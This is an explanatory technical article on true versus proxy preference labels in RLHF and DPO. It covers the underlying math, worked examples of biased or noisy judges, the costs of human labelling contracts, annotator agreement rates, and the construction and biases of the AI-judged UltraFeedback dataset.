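# True and proxy preference data in learning from human feedback: cost, sample size and mismatch

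## Two datasets that differ only in the judge

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which the model learns from choices between responses. A judge reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and adjusts the model to write more of what the judge picks. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places preference training between instruction tuning, where the model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preferences matter most where no answer key exists, as with tone, clarity or the quality of advice. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives a practical reason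 for asking judges to compare answers, which is that judging is much easier than writing, and someone who could not produce a good answer can often still recognise the better of two.

What the model learns at this stage depends on the judge. A hospital that wants a model to advise patients like an experienced doctor needs such a doctor's choices, but experienced doctors have little time for labelling. Medical students have more time and cost less, crowd workers are cheaper still, and another AI model can do the job for almost nothing. True preference data are labels from the judge whose preferences the developer wants the model to follow, and proxy preference data are labels from a cheaper substitute. Comparing two datasets that differ only in the judge is the easiest way to see how far proxy data can replace true data.

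### From a choice to a trained model

A language model assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over possible responses. Researchers call such a rule a policy, and the model before preference training the reference policy, π₀. In the setup that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) follows, the reference policy receives a prompt x and independently generates two responses, y₁ and y₂, and the judge picks one. A comparison consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label that records the winner.

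Getting from labels to something a computer can optimise takes an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical score, its reward r(x, y), and that the judge's choice depends on the difference:

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. Even an ideal judge is therefore somewhat inconsistent under this model, especially when the rewards are close. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

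The older route to a trained policy has two steps. The developer fits a learned reward model, a network that scores responses, by searching for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The developer then trains the policy to earn high scores while paying a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over prompts and the responses that the policy π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different, and the constant β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward model is accurate only for responses close to those it was trained on, and an unpenalised policy can collapse to a single high-scoring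 answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Moving r/β inside the logarithm turns that average into the KL divergence between π and the formula above, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are equal, so the formula gives the best policy. Under that policy, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and divided by Z(x).

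The sum Z(x) covers every text the model could write, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets round it by reading the solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The judge's probability of choosing y₁ now depends on nothing but the two policies, and the developer can fit π to the labels directly, by minimising the average over comparisons of

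−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser. Training on this loss raises the probability of winners relative to losers, measured against the reference policy. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy writes no new responses during training. Lambert counts Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose makers used DPO or a variant of it.

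DPO's guarantee depends on assumptions that real data can violate. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) identifies the key one as realizability, meaning that the network must be able to represent the optimal policy in the formula. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that a judge's choices may not come from any reward at all. For example, no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if a reward exists, Bradley–Terry training on enough data recovers the choice probabilities in that data exactly. If none exists, training converges to the closest probabilities that some reward could produce, as measured by KL divergence. In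 both cases, the target is the choice probabilities in the data, regardless of who made the choices.

### The true process and the proxy process

Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, describe a source of comparisons by three ingredients: a reward function, a reference policy and a distribution of prompts. To produce one comparison, the process draws a prompt x from the distribution p, has π₀ write two responses, and tosses a weighted coin that comes up heads with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Heads makes y₁ the winner and tails makes it y₂. The true judge and the proxy judge then correspond to

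true process: G† = (r†, π₀, p)

proxy process: G̃ = (r̃, π₀, p)

Both judges see prompts from the same distribution, and the same model writes the responses they compare. The only difference is the reward, which is the true reward r† in one process and the proxy reward r̃ in the other. Putting each reward into the exponential formula gives the optimal policy for that process. The developer wants the optimal policy for r†, but has a small sample from G† and can collect as large a sample from G̃ as the budget allows.

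Statisticians call a change of judge posterior drift. In preference data the input is the prompt with its two responses and the label is the winner, so replacing the judge changes the chance of each label given the input but leaves the distribution of inputs the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) distinguishes this from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the chance of each label given the input stays the same. Posterior drift is also commonly called concept drift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, calls it perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because the chance of a label given an input is exactly what a supervised model tries to estimate. Under covariate shift a developer can at least trust each label and reweight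 the examples, whereas under posterior drift the labels themselves are in doubt.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this set-up simply. Each item has 20 random features, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher scores the same items using the same features, but its weights are the true weights plus μ times a random direction. The single number μ therefore controls how bad the proxy is without changing the items. When μ = 0, the teacher's reward equals the true reward. As μ grows, the teacher's reward diverges further from the true one, and more of its labels disagree with the ground truth.

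Real datasets rarely differ only in the judge, since proxy comparisons often also contain responses from other models, which adds a covariate shift. Holding the responses fixed ensures that any damage comes from the judge, and it lets Zhu and colleagues ask under what conditions proxy data can reduce the number of true labels a developer needs.

### What unlimited proxy data can teach

Suppose the developer has no true labels and an unlimited supply of proxy labels. Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that training recovers the proxy judge's choice probabilities, and therefore the proxy reward up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this constant does not affect the optimal policy, so the developer ends up with the optimal policy for r̃. Collecting more proxy labels only makes the estimate of that policy more precise. Zhu and colleagues state the same limit,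 with the technical condition that the prompts and the reference policy must give every possibility some chance of appearing.

The true reward r† is not used to generate the proxy dataset G̃, so G̃ would be the same even if the true judge's preferences were different. Therefore, no algorithm can learn r† from G̃ unless the developer adds an assumption about how the two rewards are related.

A small example shows how much harm this does. Take one prompt with three possible responses. A is a short, careful answer, B is longer and less careful, and C is useless. The true judge's rewards for A, B and C are (2, 1, 0). The proxy judge overrates long answers, a weakness Zhu and colleagues mention in human raters, and its rewards are (1, 2, 0). For comparison, a perverse judge reverses the true order, with rewards (0, 1, 2). Let the reference policy give each response a probability of one third,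 and let β = 1.

For the true rewards, the exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The expected true reward of that policy is 2 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.24, or about 1.58. The same calculation for the other judges, with each policy still scored by the true rewards, gives the following.

| Rewards behind the labels (A, B, C) | Resulting policy (A, B, C) | Expected true reward | True reward minus KL penalty |
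|---|---|---|---|
| None: the reference policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True judge (2, 1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| Proxy judge (1, 2, 0) | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Reversed judge (0, 1, 2) | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The proxy judge is right about C and right that A and B both have some value, so training on its labels still improves on the reference policy, from 1 to 1.15. This is about a quarter of the improvement that true labels would bring. Training on the reversed judge's labels leaves the model well below where it started. Both results assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so neither is due to sampling error.

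The last column subtracts the KL penalty, about 0.27 for each trained policy, and so scores each policy by the objective the developer set out to maximise. On that measure the proxy-trained policy, at 0.89, is worse than a policy with no preference training. How much that matters depends on how much the developer cares about the penalty itself. A developer who uses it only to keep training stable would compare the policies by the previous column.

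With the proxy labels, no choice of β raises the expected true reward above 1.15, and β = 1 is almost exactly the best setting. A very large β holds the policy at the reference, where the expected true reward is 1. A very small β lets the policy put nearly all its probability on B, whose true reward is also 1. With the true labels, lowering β keeps raising the expected reward towards 2. Optimising harder by lowering β therefore helps when the reward is right, but past some point it reverses the earlier gains when the reward is wrong.

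### Pooling the two datasets

Zhu and colleagues warn that training on both kinds of label together produces a policy close to the proxy policy, because proxy labels are more abundant. The same three responses show how close the two policies are.

Say there are 1,000 true labels and 9,000 proxy labels, spread evenly over the three possible pairs. The true judge prefers A to B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the proxy judge with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. In the pooled data, A beats B with probability

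0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.27 ≈ 0.32

The pooled labels put B well ahead of A. Fitting a policy to them gives probabilities of roughly 0.28, 0.62 and 0.10 and an expected true reward of about 1.19. This is only 0.04 more than the proxy labels would have achieved alone, although the 1,000 true labels may have cost far more than the other 9,000. The true labels alone would have done much better. With about 333 of them for each pair, the estimated chance that A beats B would be 0.73 with a standard error of about 0.02, which leaves little doubt that A ranks above B. Real prompts have far more than three possible responses, which is why 1,000 true labels are seldom enough in practice and why developers use proxies.

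In this example, B ranks above A once proxy labels outnumber true ones. Counting each true label nine times would raise the pooled probability to exactly one half, a tie between a good answer and a mediocre one. A heavier weight would restore the right order but would make the proxy data nearly irrelevant.

Each judge in the example follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but when their preferences are pooled, no single set of rewards fits the mixture exactly. The discrepancy is tiny here and would be larger for judges who differ more. Training finds the closest fit, as Pukdee and colleagues describe, and the resulting rewards match neither judge's.

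*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the training algorithm's input, such as the judge's identity in pooled data. The paper proves a general rule for how training on such mixtures ranks responses. When every pair is equally likely to come up, Bradley–Terry training ranks them by Borda count, the average probability with which a response beats the others. For the pooled labels above, the Borda counts are 0.78 for B, 0.53 for A and 0.19 for C, so B comes first. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less, and the students who need the grant miss the information. A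 public dataset from Anthropic mixes judges in a comparable way, with one part favouring helpful responses and another favouring harmless ones.

An obvious remedy is to keep the two sets of labels separate, so that the algorithm can distinguish between the two judges. This stops the more numerous proxy labels from outweighing the true ones, but it leaves open how to use the proxy labels.

### Random label noise and systematic label bias

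Cheap labels can also be wrong in a way that does much less harm. A careless judge might share the true rewards (2, 1, 0) but record the wrong winner in 20% of comparisons, whatever the responses contain. The chance that A beats B then falls from 0.73 to 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64. The chance that B beats C falls by the same amount, and the chance that A beats C falls from 0.88 to 0.73. All three probabilities stay above one half, so the order A, B, C is preserved.

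The closest Bradley–Terry fit to the careless judge's labels is about (1.04, 0.52, 0), which has half the spread of the true rewards. With β = 1, this fit yields a policy with an expected true reward of 1.33, compared with 1.58 under the true rewards. This loss is smaller than the one the length-loving judge causes. Lowering β to about 0.52 offsets the smaller spread and, in this example, returns exactly the true-optimal policy.

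A more general repair changes the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label flips with a known probability ε, which in practice the developer tunes by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

[ (1 − ε) · L(label as recorded) − ε · L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. Averaged over the random flips, the contributions of the wrong labels cancel and the expression equals the loss on clean labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The guide puts most real noise between 5% and 20%.

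No flip rate can describe the judge that favours longer responses. Turning the true judge's 0.73 probability of preferring A to B into 0.27 would take a flip rate of 100%. The length-favouring judge also prefers B to C with probability 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the true judge. Random flips can't produce that increase, because they only move a probability towards one half or past it. The correction for random flips therefore doesn't work here, since the error depends on what the responses contain.

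The careless judge needs roughly three times as many labels as the true judge to establish with equal confidence that A beats B, but with enough labels the answer is right. More labels from the length-loving judge make the estimate more precise, but it stays wrong. With 100 comparisons of A and B, the estimate of A's chance of winning would be 27%, give or take 4 points, and with 10,000 it would still be 27%, give or take 0.4. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction for raters whose judgement varies with stress. Independent variations centred on a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even if each rater works alone. Whether stress shifts preference labels in this way is still a hypothesis, which the paper offers a plan for testing, but the statistical point holds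 either way.

Experiments with real preference data also show tolerance for random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that with 25% random label noise, a learned reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped winners and losers at random in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of the labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The gap between the scores of winners and losers shrank much sooner, halving at about 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The rewards in the three-response example halve at about 21%, which is between those two figures.

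Accuracy can hide that loss. At 10% corruption, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in Wu's smaller model. Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 responses and scored the picks with the model trained on clean labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones, yet the scores the corrupted model gave its own picks kept rising as the number of responses grew. Its scores correlated with length at 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels, so the model had developed a systematic preference even though its training labels were pure noise.

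Purely random flips are an idealisation. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in preference data typically depend on the example, with complex or ambiguous prompts causing more disagreement. Wu tested how much it matters which labels are wrong by swapping 30% of them in two ways. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, and the smaller model's preferences flipped on 23% of pairs. Swapping labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and 40% flipped, close to the 44% that came from swapping half of all labels at random. This weakens the hope that noise will average out, because a tired or less expert judge is most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

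The usual check on a cheap judge is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges give the same label, but it does little to distinguish carelessness from bias. In the three-response example, two labels from the true judge on the same comparison match only 67% of the time, since close calls go either way. A fresh label from the true judge matches the careless judge's label 60% of the time and the length-loving judge's 58% of the time. If the careless judge slipped in 26% of comparisons instead of 20%, the two rates would be equal, though the careless judge's labels would still put A first and the length-loving judge's would still put B first. Rates this low occur in practice. The 50 participants in one of Wu's experiments agreed with the labels in Anthropic's dataset 56% of the time, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. To find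 out whether a proxy is careless or biased, a developer needs true labels on some of the comparisons the proxy labeled, to see which ones the two judges disagree on and whether, for instance, the proxy keeps choosing the longer response in them.

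## What a contract for human preference labels costs

A developer needs true labels to check a proxy, and usually has to buy them from data vendors, companies that recruit annotators (paid judges) and deliver the finished comparisons. Lambert, who once commissioned human data at the AI company Hugging Face, describes a typical contract costing about $500,000, which is small for the field. It runs for six weeks, and the vendor delivers a batch every week.

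### Six weekly batches

A new buyer may struggle to get a contract. Vendors have a limited supply of annotators, and Lambert writes that vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches to encourage a team to keep buying. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which may be one reason that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

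The buyer and vendor then agree on long instructions that set priorities and settle awkward cases, such as whether a correct but curt answer beats a friendly one with a small mistake. The instructions OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, include pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Someone on the buyer's side has to write the instructions, and the annotators have to learn them. The buyer also has to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, and often can't move the date if it turns out to be better to wait for the next version of the model.

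The first weeks of deliveries are for calibration. The developer reads the labels, finds where annotators misunderstood the instructions or where the instructions were unclear, and asks for changes. Lambert expects buyers to throw away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. If a developer discards two of six equal batches, each label it keeps costs 50% more than the contract price.

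By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Developers need software that can train on each batch as it arrives, or they will learn too late what to ask the vendor to fix. A team doing this for the first time may reach the last weeks without any improvement and still have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model it has little faith in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels they never used in a final model.

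Quality control requires more labor. In Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "The doctors who train AI models can't go on", a medical graduate describes scoring the answers of an internet company's health assistant. Two people scored every conversation and argued until they agreed, and a team leader then reviewed their verdict. Some labels also go unused after delivery. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies choose and teach values, Anthropic's 2022 project left out comparisons in which the crowd worker's preference was at the weakest level on the scale, though the company had presumably paid for them.

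### Labels that go stale

A preference label is also useful for only a short time. It compares two responses from a particular model, and after further training that model writes different responses. In the notation of the formal model, the true reward r† stays the same while the reference policy π₀ changes, so the old labels are still correct but cover fewer of the choices the developer now cares about. Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, which means comparisons between responses from the current model or a closely related one.

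*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its Llama 2 models. Each annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, chose one and rated it as significantly, somewhat, slightly or negligibly better than the other. The public datasets from Anthropic's 2022 project held about 166,000 comparisons, and OpenAI's summarisation dataset held about 177,000. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model on the growing collection. Before each new round, it gathered labels on the latest version's responses to keep its learned reward model accurate on them. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data after Meta had collected more than a million comparisons.

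Meta also used other people's labels. While its own were still arriving, it began training its reward models on public datasets, the largest of which had about a million comparisons from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. It kept these datasets in the mixture later because it saw no harm from them. Meta's final helpfulness model combined all its own helpfulness labels with an equal amount of other data, some of it Meta's own safety labels, so outside labels made up less than half of the mixture. In the three-response example, proxy labels outnumbered true ones nine to one, so Meta's choice conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier warning about pooling.

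*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. Meta used only the latest batches to train the policy directly with DPO, but older labels could still help score responses because Meta trained its reward model on all the labels it had.

Preference labels go stale as models change, which makes cheap judges more attractive. An AI judge can label a new model's responses within hours, whereas a developer may have to book a panel of specialists before the model exists.

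### Prices per label and per hour

In his book, Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, and one from an AI judge less than a cent. At $1 to $10 each, Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost between $1.4 million and $14 million. A $500,000 contract would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons before any are discarded, and fewer if the judges are rare specialists.

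Specialists usually charge by the hour. In November 2025, Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors were in some cases earning hundreds of dollars an hour to help improve AI models. Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, says Mercor, a large recruiter for this work, paid $20 to $185 an hour. Surge AI, a rival, offered start-up chief executives and venture capitalists up to $1,000 an hour. Two months later, Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, reported an average rate of $86 an hour at Mercor, according to the company. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), also relaying Bloomberg, listed advertised hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists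 and up to $120 for software engineers.

The rates that recruiting platforms advertise for medical experts vary widely. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for medicine and nursing in early December 2026 was $180 an hour on the best-paying platform and $37 on the lowest-paying. For law, the medians ranged from $20 to $141. Some of the spread arises because platforms hire in different countries, and some probably reflects seniority. In China, according to Yicai, medical AI jobs pay between 10,000 and 50,000 yuan a month, and the better-paid ones require more years of clinical work and a higher professional rank.

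General annotators cost less. Prolific, a British platform that supplies paid participants for research, advertises up to $25 an hour for their AI training work and up to $150 for lawyers. All these rates cover a mixture of tasks, such as comparing responses, writing model answers and drawing up marking schemes. They are also what the worker receives, so the developer pays more to cover the vendor's share.

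### What $500,000 buys

The cost of a comparison depends on how long it takes. An average example in Meta's data, including the conversation so far and one response, had almost 800 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or about 600 words. Reading that and the second response takes about three minutes. A careful judge of medical advice would also want to check a dose or a guideline. Suppose each comparison takes a human judge ten minutes and the developer spends the whole sum on pay.

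| Judge | Assumed price | Cost per comparison | Comparisons for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | $180 an hour | $30 | about 16,700 |
| Crowd worker | $25 an hour | about $4.17 | 120,000 |
| AI judge | 1 cent per label | $0.01 | 50 million |

One label from a doctor costs as much as seven from crowd workers or 3,000 from an AI judge. These figures assume that a person takes ten minutes per label, which is a guess. At five minutes, the same budget would buy twice as many human labels, but each would still cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as one from the AI judge.

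The table's figures for the doctor are optimistic. Suppose that two doctors judge each comparison, a third spends as long reviewing it, and the developer discards the first two of six batches. About 3,700 usable comparisons remain, at $135 each, which would allow a partial audit of a cheaper proxy. With 50 medical topics, there would be 74 comparisons per topic, enough to estimate the agreement rate between doctor and proxy on each topic with a standard error of five or six percentage points. This would reveal a topic on which the proxy is badly wrong but miss many smaller faults.

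No developer needs 50 million labels from an AI judge. An AI-labeled dataset as large as Meta's would cost about $14,000, less than 3% of the budget. These proxy labels are so cheap that a developer can spend nearly all the money on human labels, which leaves the separate problem of choosing which comparisons people should see.

### How often people agree

A developer who pays $135 for a label might hope that another expert would give the same one. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), where annotators chose between summaries of online posts. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error are two and four percentage points, so the two rates may not really differ. Both are well above the 63% and 56% mentioned earlier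 for Anthropic's dataset. This may be partly because a judge can check a summary against the original post, while an open conversation often has no source to check a reply against.

Low agreement does not have to mean that anyone was careless or wanted something different. Take two judges with identical rewards who each pick the higher-scoring response with probability p, independently of each other. They give the same label when both pick it or both miss it, so their agreement rate is

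p² + (1 − p)²

If all comparisons are equally hard, an agreement rate of 73% corresponds to p ≈ 0.84 and one of 63% to p ≈ 0.75. The 63% for Anthropic's dataset could therefore come from researchers and crowd workers who had the same preferences and each picked the better response three times in four, or from two groups with consistent but different preferences.

Some comparisons are much harder than others. Meta reports that its annotators agreed more often when the two responses were clearly different, and its reward models were also more accurate on those pairs. The helpfulness model predicted 81% of the annotators' choices when they had called the winner significantly better, but only 55% when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Overall it predicted 63%. The model was trained on an enormous number of labels, so this modest score is probably due in large part to close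 pairs on which the annotators' own choices were nearly arbitrary.

Asking several people about the same comparison helps with this kind of disagreement, but not with mistakes they all tend to make. If each judge is right 75% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is right about 84% of the time, at three times the price.

### Whose preferences the labels record

Even if annotators agreed perfectly, their opinion might not be the one that matters. A paid annotator decides which response better fits the instructions, and the instructions express the developer's view of a good answer. Meta, for example, left out of its safety data every comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, reasoning that people would also prefer the safer response. In those cases the annotators' choices were a proxy for Meta's own rule, which was the true standard.

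Outsiders can't easily tell how closely annotators follow instructions, because companies rarely publish both the instructions and the labels. In his lecture on preference data, Lambert lists as open questions whether annotators apply the instructions or their own values, and whether the choices they make at work carry over to the people who later use the model.

Working conditions can also affect the labels. The medical graduate in Yicai's article describes an unwritten rule against giving full marks too often. The team leader sent back work with too many perfect scores, so the raters looked for faults in answers they thought were very good. They were scoring single conversations, but if raters did the same when comparing two excellent answers, an invented fault would decide between them. American data workers interviewed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the labour groups AWU-CWA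 and TechEquity, complained of time pressure, inadequate training and unclear criteria for judging their work. Raters in those conditions have good reason to judge answers by features they can see quickly, such as length.

A rater's professional title does not guarantee true preference data either. The graduate in Yicai's article did not need much clinical experience to get the job, and thought that someone fresh from a first medical degree could have passed the interview with a little preparation. Labels from such a rater are a proxy for the judgement of an experienced doctor. Another interviewee, a dermatologist with more than 20 years of practice, was paid by the hour to name likely diseases from photographs, with no other information. In a clinic she could have asked how long the rash had been there, so even her answers were a poor substitute for her judgement under normal conditions.

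The developer could instead collect preferences from the model's users. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024. Unlike hired annotators, these voters judge answers to their own questions. But they vote soon after reading, so a patient may well prefer the answer that calls a mole harmless and regret it a year later. Lambert describes a related bias in annotators, who can favour answers that agree with or flatter them even when those answers are less truthful.

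Lambert's lecture cites two economists: Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that what people choose is an incomplete guide to what they prefer, and Albert Hirschman, who pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a student may pick the chatbot that writes her essay while wishing she wanted the one that makes her write it herself. A comparison of the two chatbots records her choice but not that wish.

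Which labels count as true therefore depends on what the developer wants to achieve. For the hospital in the opening example, r† is the reward behind an experienced doctor's choices. If the aim is instead for patients to be healthier a year later, even that doctor's labels are a proxy, though they arrive much sooner than the outcome. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the test for bias compares labels with those of the judge the developer has chosen as the standard, so it can miss errors that the judge shares. For example, if doctors and students both trust confident answers too much, their labels will agree on the comparisons where both are wrong.

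## Public preference datasets labelled by AI models

Few developers can spend $500,000 on a labelling contract, so teams that publish their models openly often download a free dataset in which an AI judge has chosen the preferred answers. Lambert writes that developers began using AI judges soon after RLHF became popular. They first used the judges to replace human preference labels, and later to evaluate finished models and grade answers against written criteria. UltraFeedback, from 2023, is one of the most widely used of these datasets.

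### How UltraFeedback turns scores into comparisons

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) set out to build a general preference dataset larger than open developers could afford to collect from people. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and another 20,000 from two sets of AI-written instructions. The rest came from a large collection of standard language tasks and two sets of trick questions, such as ones with a false premise.

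For each prompt, UltraFeedback drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It also gave each model a principle to follow, so that the responses would differ more. This produced 255,864 responses. The pool includes several sizes of the same model family, because models in a family write in a similar style but differ in ability. Without them, only the strong models might write in a polished style, and a reward model could then learn to score polish instead of quality.

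GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the response expresses the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. It had a written description of each score and had to explain each score it gave. It scored all four responses to a prompt together, which made it more likely to apply the same standard to each.

In each comparison, the response with the higher average of the four scores wins. The four responses to each prompt form six pairs, so the prompts could yield about 384,000 comparisons. The dataset has 340,025, presumably because pairs with equal averages have no winner.

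Giving the four aspects equal weight affects which answer wins. Suppose one medical answer scores 5 on three aspects and 2 on truthfulness, while another scores 4 on all four. The first wins with an average of 4.25, although a doctor would probably choose the second. The proxy reward r̃ therefore depends both on GPT-4's scores and on how Cui and colleagues chose to combine them.

Open developers had good reasons to adopt UltraFeedback. It was free, covered many kinds of task and had at least twice as many comparisons as any other open preference dataset that Cui and colleagues listed. It also seemed to work for training reward models. A model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four other datasets 66.8% of the time on average. Adding human-labelled data from three of those datasets raised the average to 71.0%. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%,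 so the human labels helped mainly with the kinds of comparison they came from.

Other datasets later incorporated data from UltraFeedback. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that UltraFeedback overlaps substantially with TuluDPO, the comparisons used to train the open model Tülu 3.

### Where UltraFeedback departs from the formal model

Like the formal model, UltraFeedback has prompts, pairs of responses and a judge whose choices follow a score. Because the text is separate from the labels, doctors could relabel the same pairs. The two sets of labels would then differ only in the judge, like the true and proxy processes G† and G̃.

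However, two different models write the responses in each pair, rather than a single reference policy π₀, and usually neither is the model the developer wants to train. The developer then faces a covariate shift as well as a change of judge, and reweighting the data can correct only the covariate shift.

The labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model either. In that model, the winner of each comparison is random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in reward. Comparing two fixed averages gives the same winner every time, so the winner's probability is 1, which σ(t) approaches only as the difference in reward grows without limit. A win by 4.25 to 4 therefore produces the same label as a win by 5 to 1. The comparisons also depend on one another, because each response appears in up to three pairs and one bad score can make all three labels wrong.

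It is also unclear whose preferences GPT-4's labels represent. To check its judgement, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, allowing ties. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another between 55% and 58% of the time. These rates look low partly because there were three possible answers, so random guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 matched the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. It could therefore replace one student about as well as another student could, but the test included no experts.

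### Position, length and style

The order in which AI judges see responses can influence which one they prefer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2 models. They showed each judge two summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. The largest model picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of pairs. A smaller model did so in 21% of pairs and the smallest in 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the summary shown first, while the two smaller models nearly always favoured the one shown second.

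Lee and colleagues corrected for this by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the answers, which doubles the price. A developer can also randomise the order of the two responses, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where they combined repeated judgements from several AI models. Position then adds random noise to the labels of the affected pairs without favouring any type of response. This noise can still do harm, because position probably matters most when two responses are close in quality, and in Wu's experiments wrong labels on close pairs did the most damage.

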